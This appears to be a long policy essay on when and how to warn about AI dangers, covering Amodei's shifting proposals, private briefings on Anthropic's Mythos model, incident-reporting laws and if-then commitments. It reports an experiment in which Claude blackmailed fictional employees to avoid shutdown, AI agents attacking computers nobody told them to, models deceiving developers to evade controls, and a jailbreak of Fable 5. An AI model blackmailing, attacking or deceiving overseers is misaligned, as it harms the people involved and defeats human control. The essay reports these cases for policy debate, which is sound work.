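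Clark also regrets how thin the evidence was. OpenAI had compared machine-written news with real news, which gave that part of the discussion some factual basis. But it had run no such experiment on impersonation, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

Clark also suspects that other groups built and published comparable models partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had released GPT-2 without delay. Holding back the model could not have worked for long anyway. Clark's rough estimates, doubled to be cautious, put the cost of training a model like GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the later figure at about $20.

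By 2024 Clark had become wary of licences for AI developers, worldwide shutdowns and new government bodies to police the industry. He argued that governments rarely give power back, so the power they receive now is the minimum they will have later. He preferred a few measures that would be useful in any future, and still backed the 2019 proposal that governments should track what AI can do and how it affects society. But he conceded that if the technology kept improving as he expected, significant regulation might be necessary.

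People still cite GPT-2 to dismiss new warnings. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in 2026 and later released a version with safeguards, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused it of playing the media. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he cited OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 as an earlier example. But the software developer Simon Willison, who also knew the GPT-2 story well, expected Anthropic's caution to be justified, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had shown specific software flaws that the model had found, whereas OpenAI had mostly offered predictions. This is roughly what supporters of waiting would expect, since evidence can persuade people who remember an earlier scare. It also suggests that people may still believe a later warning after a premature one.

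### An official's ordinary day

In his 2025 essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", published in *Import AI 410*, Clark says that people who fear AI could end the world often don't realise how crazy they sound. He asks the reader to imagine a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a land war in Europe, a risk of inflation, growing tension between the United States and China, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD arrives to say that something like a god is two years away and everyone will die unless the government acts.

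Just learning about AI is extra work for the official's staff, who also handle issues such as medical care and jobs. Experts also disagree. Some dismiss AI as hype, some think it is important but oppose regulating it, and some expect it to kill everyone.

Each possible response then creates opposition. Export controls on chips anger a very large industry and raise tension with other countries. A new institute takes people and money from other causes. If the official negotiates voluntary promises, the companies will have more staff and better information, and critics will say the industry has captured the government. A new law uses up political favours, and opponents will criticise its effects for years.

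An official who succeeds gets little reward. They may have delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and few others expected. The AI expert then returns to thank them, but adds that what they did was the minimum and that the danger has since grown.

Clark was describing how hard this work is, and did not mean to excuse officials or criticise the people who warn them. But a supporter of waiting can argue from his description that an official can take on only a few hard fights, and that anyone who gives a warning without evidence is asking the official to take on one of them on trust. Someone who favours warning early can reply that the learning and bargaining take years, so they should begin before the danger is plain.

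### Amodei changes course

During 2026 Amodei asked for progressively stronger measures, and each time he explained what had changed. He published his January essay on the 26th (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In it he supported chip export controls and laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than existed then, and with enough knowledge of the danger to write rules that had some chance of working. Disclosure was meant to supply that knowledge, and he added that an honest search might also find evidence that there was no danger.

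Amodei already had some worrying results. In one laboratory experiment, Anthropic's model Claude believed it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from other leading developers often did the same. Amodei treated such demonstrations as a reason for developers to spend money on safety and publish what they found, but he did not think they justified heavy legal burdens on companies that doubted the danger.

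By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence of AI's power and risks, writing that it had become "undeniable" in the previous few months. His main example was Mythos Preview's ability to find weaknesses in software. He now wanted the government to treat the most capable models somewhat as it treats aircraft. Independent testers would examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He still did not propose anything tougher, writing "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173* called this "another soft-pedaling essay".

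The evidence that Amodei stressed in June was about cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. His proposal therefore covered dangers for which the evidence was not yet as clear. He treated proof of one danger as some reason to prepare for others, which partly supports the argument for warning early.

On Saturday 12 September (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), Amodei called on developers to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. The attack did little damage, but he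 feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

He wanted companies to leave enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to check the work, but he did not ask them to stop training models. He promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also called for coordination, first among developers in democracies and then between governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed with principles for legislation.

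New evidence explains only part of Amodei's change of position. In January he had called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", chiefly because authoritarian countries would continue anyway. Faster progress and a hacking incident don't obviously make those countries more willing to stop. By September he thought companies in democracies could coordinate without giving up the American lead, so he had also changed his mind about what was feasible. The reversal was smaller than his wording suggests, because in January he had already allowed for a slight slowdown if export controls held rivals back.

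By Amodei's own estimates, this approach can also leave little time. In June he wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and in September he thought a disastrous swarm might be possible within a year. A defender of waiting can answer that companies can begin voluntary measures at once, and that the disclosure laws of 2025 had laid some groundwork. Even so, anyone who began work on binding rules only when Amodei called the evidence undeniable would probably not have finished by the date he feared such a swarm might be possible.

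### Objections and replies

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Amodei's history of the backlash. He mainly blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and adds that people treated the fact that nobody had died yet as a sign that the danger was overblown. He agrees that worried people made mistakes, and says he called the pause letter one at the time. But he thinks most of them were extraordinarily restrained, and that restraint has a drawback too: "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." His example is Amodei's phrase "autonomy risks", which is easy to pass over for a reader who would rather not think about AI killing everyone.

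A supporter of waiting could accept much of this. If rich opponents will attack any warning, people who warn have more reason to avoid confident claims that nobody can back up. Mowshowitz's remark about the passage of time helps the case for waiting, because it means the public counted quiet years against the people who had warned. His point about plain speech is harder to answer. Amodei could have used blunter words without claiming more certainty, and vague language protects a speaker's credibility only because it leaves listeners unsure what the warning was.

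Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic used the argument for precise, limited rules against SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing that he considers remarkably precise. Less than two years after that debate, Amodei himself was asking for mandatory testing. An opponent of waiting can say that California would by then have had more than a year of practice if the bill had become law. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill because rules written in 2024 would probably have required tests for the wrong things. Nobody can check this now, but legislators can choose rules that are easy to amend.

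A deeper disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Harlan Stewart of MIRI, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies have reversed it. They should have to show that their project won't destroy the world, but instead they ask critics for definitive proof that it will. Amodei says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to make significant sacrifices itself, but a law also imposes sacrifices on people who don't believe in the danger, so it needs more support. Stewart's side can reply that building the technology imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. Amodei's distinction is persuasive when a company is deciding what precautions to take, but much less so when it is deciding whether to keep building.

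People who say they are waiting for strong evidence seldom say in advance what would count. In January Amodei asked for evidence of imminent, concrete danger, but didn't name a test result or type of accident that would meet that standard. In September he was persuaded partly by an incident he acknowledged was easy to dismiss. Someone else with the same standard could have dismissed it and kept waiting, and nobody could have shown that they were being inconsistent.

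He would probably reply that people can't describe the decisive evidence for the same reason they can't write good early rules. He says Anthropic has repeatedly drawn lines in its safety policy that seemed important beforehand and looked silly later. He can also point out that he changed his own position within months. But this justifies only the lack of an exact threshold. Someone who can't name the precise result that would persuade them can usually name a few events that would, such as AI agents attacking outsiders without instructions, and can publish the list before any of them happens.

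Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer later rules, since they can grow in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had managed two consecutive profitable quarters. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Clark also works at Anthropic, so two of the best-known people to have argued for waiting work for a company with a stake in the answer.

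But the argument does not depend on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh raised the worry about credibility while working at a university. The disclosure laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so they apply to Anthropic but not to its smallest rivals. Critics also accuse developers of self-interest when they raise the alarm. Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, warns that when OpenAI says its AI is dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful. Developers can be suspected of self-interest whether they warn or wait, so the suspicion can't show which of them is right about timing. It does give the public a reason to want someone other than a developer to decide when the evidence is strong enough.

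## Warning officials in private

A private warning lets officials see evidence that would be dangerous to publish. If the danger never comes, the warning won't have given the public a reason to doubt the next one. Computer security researchers have long followed a similar practice when they find a flaw in a program, telling its maker first and often allowing about 90 days for a repair before they publish. But people who warn about AI often have no repair to propose and no agreed date for publication, so the usefulness of a private warning depends heavily on who hears it and what they can do about it.

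### The channels and the law

A developer doesn't need a law to brief officials directly. It chooses whom to brief, such as a minister, a security agency or a committee of legislators, and those officials can use the powers they already have, from calling in bank executives to restricting exports. The public learns of the meeting only if someone discloses it.

Government institutes can check a developer's claims themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models before release under voluntary agreements. They can press a developer to fix a safeguard and can alert other parts of government, but neither can forbid a release. The public sees only what the institute or the developer chooses to publish. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has taken a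 key role in a newer voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

Some private reports are compulsory. SB 53, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include a catastrophe caused by a model and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office can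 pass reports to the governor, legislators and federal agencies, but cannot order a company to withdraw a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. It can order a company to restrict or recall a model, which California's office cannot do. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, with the shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office must protect trade secrets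 and other confidential information, so the public may never hear of a report.

Most incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor channel for early warnings. Two less prominent reporting duties could give earlier warning. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers that signed the European code give the AI Office a report on each model's risks at about the time of release. Officials could learn of a worrying trend from either document before anyone is harmed.

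Employees can warn officials when their company won't. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rules. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it does not protect those who go to the press.

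Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, so it may not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. An employee who reports a breach to an authority and sees no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, can go public and remain protected. So can an employee with reasonable grounds to believe that a breach puts the public in imminent danger.

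### What Anthropic told officials about Mythos

Anthropic used the first of these channels in the spring of 2026, when it was privately telling senior US officials, before it announced Mythos Preview, that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the warning on 29 March, nine days before the announcement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* says that Fortune had also obtained an unpublished blog post about the model, which Anthropic had exposed through human error and a badly configured publishing system.

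A company official told reporters that the early briefings described the model's full capabilities, for both attack and defence. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* reports that the recipients included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. So most of what the public knows about the content of these meetings comes from the company that gave the warning.

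Senior officials reacted quickly. About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies about the security of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance, who had championed deregulation of AI, grew increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to sources cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

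Two weeks after the announcement, CISA, the agency with the most obvious use for the warning, still had no access to the model, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which revealed this, noted that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but could not establish whether the agency's troubles explained the delay. CISA got full access in about the second week of June but still lacked clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

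Anthropic kept briefing officials after the announcement. It met the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). At the time, the company was challenging the Pentagon in court for labelling it a supply chain risk after it objected to the use of its technology in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Officials still listened, but a company in that position could not count on their goodwill.

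### The tests on classified systems

Anthropic also worked with US intelligence agencies, which ran Mythos against some of their most secret computer systems to look for weaknesses. The public learned of this on 11 June, when Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

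Twelve days later, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported a milder account from an unnamed US official. The official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. An attacker who knows of a weakness may still need days to get in, or may never succeed. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stressed that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody had claimed any real system was compromised. The earlier, more dramatic account had spread faster.

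The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. The official did not say how many systems had weaknesses or what the model achieved later in the exercise, and Warner may have heard a fuller briefing or may have reduced a careful one to a striking sentence. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders could not tell which. Sharing the results privately served the agencies well, because they learned of flaws they could repair before an enemy found them, but the public heard only an alarming remark and, nearly two weeks later, an anonymous correction.

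### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted defenders. On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

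The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had described their evidence to the company only verbally. Anthropic understood that they were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It replied that testers, including the US government and the UK institute, had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release any model.

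Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the companies helping Anthropic to secure software with Mythos. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. If that is right, the researchers had bypassed a safeguard without reaching any ability unique to Fable 5.

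On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

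Outside experts mostly took the company's side. In a letter to the government, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives said that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away could help America's adversaries. Many of the signatories used such tools in their work, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own warnings, since the company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The detailed public account of the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which was losing business while the order was in force.

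The White House order also cut off some of the people it was presumably meant to protect. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

### The letter to Roosevelt

The best-known private warning about a new technology is the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, drafted most of it and relied on Einstein's fame to get President Franklin Roosevelt's attention. The warning was early, but more careful than most public campaigns. Einstein described a chain reaction in uranium as very likely and a bomb as possible but much less certain. He asked for little, mainly a permanent contact between the government and the physicists, and help finding money for experiments.

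Einstein's letter warning Roosevelt about atomic bombs took ten weeks to reach him. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October 1939, after Germany had invaded Poland. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which met within days and agreed to provide $6,000 for experiments. Einstein wrote again in March 1940 because so little was happening. In the summer of 1941, British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their findings to Washington, where the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, locked them in a safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Roosevelt approved a full effort to build the bomb that October, more than two years after Einstein signed the letter.

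The Manhattan Project, the American programme that followed, built the weapon that Szilard had feared Germany would build, while Germany never came close. In 1945 dozens of the project's scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima. Einstein, whom the army had refused a security clearance, said later that he would not have taken part if he had known the Germans would fail.

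The scientists had told the president about both a danger and an opportunity. A briefing on what an AI model can do in attack and defence also describes both. An official who hears that a new model can break into almost anything may want to protect the country from it and also to use it. The comparison has limits, because Roosevelt was preparing for a possible war with a particular enemy, and the physicists needed the state's money to go any further. An AI developer already has the dangerous system and can decide not to sell it.

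### Arguments for and against secrecy

Szilard's fear of a German bomb proved unfounded, but because he had raised it in private, he lost no standing with the public. False alarms can still make officials less likely to act on the next warning, since the same few people may hear them all. Private warnings also protect public trust only while they stay secret. News of Mythos leaked within weeks, and Warner's sentence reached the public without the qualifications that the official later added.

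Keeping details away from attackers is a stronger reason for secrecy. If Anthropic had published every software flaw in April, criminals could have exploited the unrepaired ones. Secrecy may also have helped in 1940, when Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, misled partly by a faulty measurement of their own, relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But secrecy can also alert people. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

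Outsiders can't check a secret warning, which leaves room for both exaggeration and unfair dismissal. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic partly addressed this for flaws that still needed repair by promising details later and publishing a cryptographic hash of them in the meantime. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can work back from it to the document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This stops a warner from rewriting a prediction afterwards, but sceptics still have to wait, and it doesn't help with evidence that will never be safe to publish, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

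Officials can also ignore a private warning with almost no consequences for themselves, because few people will know that they received it. That is why Briggs could leave the British findings in his safe. American officials responded quickly in 2026, but the warning was already public, so nobody can say how fast they would have moved if it had stayed private. Axios had reported the warning before Vance and Bessent questioned the company heads, and the bankers met on the day of Anthropic's public announcement.

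When officials do act, whoever warned them has no say in how. The Amazon researchers found a way around some safeguards, and the government responded by barring every foreigner from two products. Anthropic had spent months telling officials how dangerous such models could be, then found their reaction to a small flaw excessive. It had no public evidence from the government to rebut and no published standard to appeal to. The company then asked for blocking powers under a transparent process set out in law.

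A developer that briefs officials chooses what to show them. It can stress a danger that makes its product look powerful, or one that its rivals handle badly, and leave out a failure of its own. Tests by government institutes reduce this problem because officials can choose what to look for, though under voluntary agreements the developer still decides which models to hand over. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised officials access to its safeguards, its technical staff and, early on, any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. That would make selective briefing harder, but the company could still argue about which models qualify. Protected reports by employees can also reveal what a briefing omitted.

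Private warnings work least well when the remedy is a new law. The executive branch can fund research or restrict exports based on a secret briefing, and Congress paid for the Manhattan Project although most of its members did not know what it was. But a government can't regulate an industry in secret, because companies have to know the rules. Legislators also have to explain to voters why they are imposing costs on a popular product, and they seldom pursue such a law unless voters are already asking for it. The members of the House committee that Anthropic briefed in May could not easily cite what they had heard in confidence.

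A deadline for publication can remove some of these weaknesses. A researcher could give officials the full evidence and tell them that a version without the dangerous details will appear in three months. Officials would have time to prepare, and if they did nothing, the public could ask why. The European whistleblower rules work somewhat like this for people who report breaches of the law. But the researcher gives up much of the protection against looking wrong, because the warning becomes public whether or not the evidence has improved, unless officials find a mistake before the deadline.

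## Preparing now and deciding later

Someone who believes AI may become dangerous doesn't have to ask for every precaution at once. Training inspectors, agreeing on tests and writing emergency powers into law take a long time and cost fairly little. Halting development of new models is far more expensive, and would be a mistake if the danger didn't exist. Many people therefore favour asking for the preparations now and leaving the expensive measures until evidence arrives. This eases the evidence dilemma but doesn't remove it. An official who prepares can respond sooner if the danger is real, and has wasted some money and effort if it never comes.

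The plan works only if someone notices the evidence when it comes and people then do what they agreed to do.

### If-then commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise or rule made now that takes effect only if a stated sign of danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, set out the best-known version, "if-then commitments", in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank. In the general form given in a follow-up that December (Karnofsky, 2024), a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if those protections are not ready.

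Karnofsky's leading example is a model that can advise people on building weapons as well as a human expert could. For biological weapons, a full commitment might have these parts:

- **Sign of danger:** The model can guide someone with basic training in biology through making a weapon.
- **Test:** Testers ask the model questions that experts can answer but that are hard to look up. If it does well, they run a trial in which novices attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some with only the internet.
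- **Response:** The developer holds the model back until ordinary users can't get such help from it, even by trying to trick it, and until its weights are well protected against theft.
- **Who checks:** The developer runs the tests, and a government institute repeats them and attacks the safeguards.

Two people who disagree about when the danger will come, or whether it will come, can both accept this promise. The Carnegie paper stresses that they need to agree only on what to do if it does. But this also makes the promise easy to give. A sceptic who signs because they never expect to have to keep it may look for a way out when a test comes back positive.

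By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by a summit in France the following February. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Its revised framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises in the framework not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, described the requirements as stronger.

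The new version was looser in other respects. OpenAI dropped mass persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate protections ready. It argued that stopping would do little good while competitors carried on.

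That argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could have raised it when it made the promise. A company that expects fierce competition when danger arrives should say in advance what it will do if its rivals don't stop. Otherwise the public may count on a protection that disappears when it is needed.

### Rules that produce evidence

A promise to respond to signs of danger is useless if nobody looks for them. Governments can require developers to look for them, and even researchers who disagree about how much proof should come before regulation tend to support such a requirement.

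In *Science* in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors argued that policy should follow evidence and also help produce it faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, because seriously testing a model's safeguards involves trying to get round them. Many companies' terms of service forbid this, so an honest researcher risks a ban or a lawsuit. The paper ends by recommending if-then protocols like those governments already use in fiscal and disaster policy.

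Some members of the group had published an essay in 2024 calling for a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a dangerous capability, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out that this closely resembled if-then commitments. But the essay also said that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

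Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to that essay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, five months before the *Science* paper came out. They argue that demanding too much evidence before any regulation makes the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Unless companies are required to keep records, they can therefore demand proof of harm and also avoid creating the documents that might provide it.

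Casper and his co-authors also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three unattributed quotations and ask the reader to guess who said each. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and another is from members of Congress who opposed an AI bill in 2024.

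The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't prove that asking for more evidence on AI is a delaying tactic. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, while nobody in 2024 had comparable data on AI catastrophes. A demand for evidence is a delaying tactic if the evidence already exists, or if the person demanding it opposes looking for it. The *Science* paper meets neither condition, and it acknowledges that the tobacco and oil industries misused scientific uncertainty. Casper and colleagues had complained that five of the 2024 essay's seventeen authors failed to disclose ties to companies. The *Science* paper lists several such ties.

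The most useful idea in the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and his co-authors accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules reduce the uncertainty and do much less harm than a ban if the danger is not real.

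They list 15 goals for such rules and check how far six countries and the European Union had met them by February 2025. The results for six of the goals follow.

| Goal | Fully met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the most capable models with the government | China, EU, South Korea | United States | Brazil, Canada, UK |
| Independent risk assessments | None | China, EU, South Korea | Brazil, Canada, UK, United States |
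| Reports on a model's uses and effects after release | EU | None | All six countries |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | None | Brazil, Canada, South Korea, UK, United States |
| Incident reporting | Brazil, EU | None | Canada, China, South Korea, UK, United States |
| Letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers | None | None | All seven |

The EU had fully met nine of the 15 goals. The UK and the United States had each met only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI risks. Brazil's result is too high because Casper and his co-authors counted its AI bill as law when only the Senate had passed it. The US result is out of date because California has since introduced incident reports and some protection for whistleblowers.

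Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden, but large developers had already promised to do much of this work voluntarily. Companies may also object that the paperwork will lead to harsher laws. Casper and his co-authors reply that legislators who go further because of the information will be acting on evidence, as supporters of evidence-based policy want. This is a good answer to anyone who asks for proof before regulation, but it will not reassure a company that expects legislators to overreact to whatever it discloses.

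The two groups differ over which developers such rules should cover. Casper and his co-authors defend thresholds based on cost or computing power for process rules, because the worst a badly placed threshold can do is make some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Bommasani and his co-authors warn against relying entirely on such measures, and a later disclosure supports them. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model, though it also counts computing power used in later training. A threshold that is too high can therefore miss models that legislators meant to cover, which is a worse error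 than requiring unnecessary forms.

### Tools for slowing down

Governments may one day want to slow AI development, but they would struggle to do it now. They would need to know how much computing power each developer was using and for what, and each country would need a way to check that others were slowing down too. Employees of frontier developers asked the US government, in the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for this. They did not say that anyone should use the tools yet. They considered the work urgent because leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

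The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm provides this kind of common knowledge. Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape the letter's language, so the letter was less of an employee revolt than it may have looked.

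On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and submit it to outside testing. They would also have to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. The remaining principles concern the pace of development, including a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself.

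Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later frontier models. This modest delay would apply before anyone has shown that a given model is dangerous, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

Lifland estimates that if the rule applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. They suggest that the starting version would do little by itself, and that the rule's effect depends largely on whether the agency ever uses its power to extend the wait.

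Anthropic also acted on its own, adopting a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would delay those two milestones by about two and four weeks if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. He estimates the effect of the six-week delay at only two or three days, because research at the company continues in the meantime.

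### Which measure to use

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say where it should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

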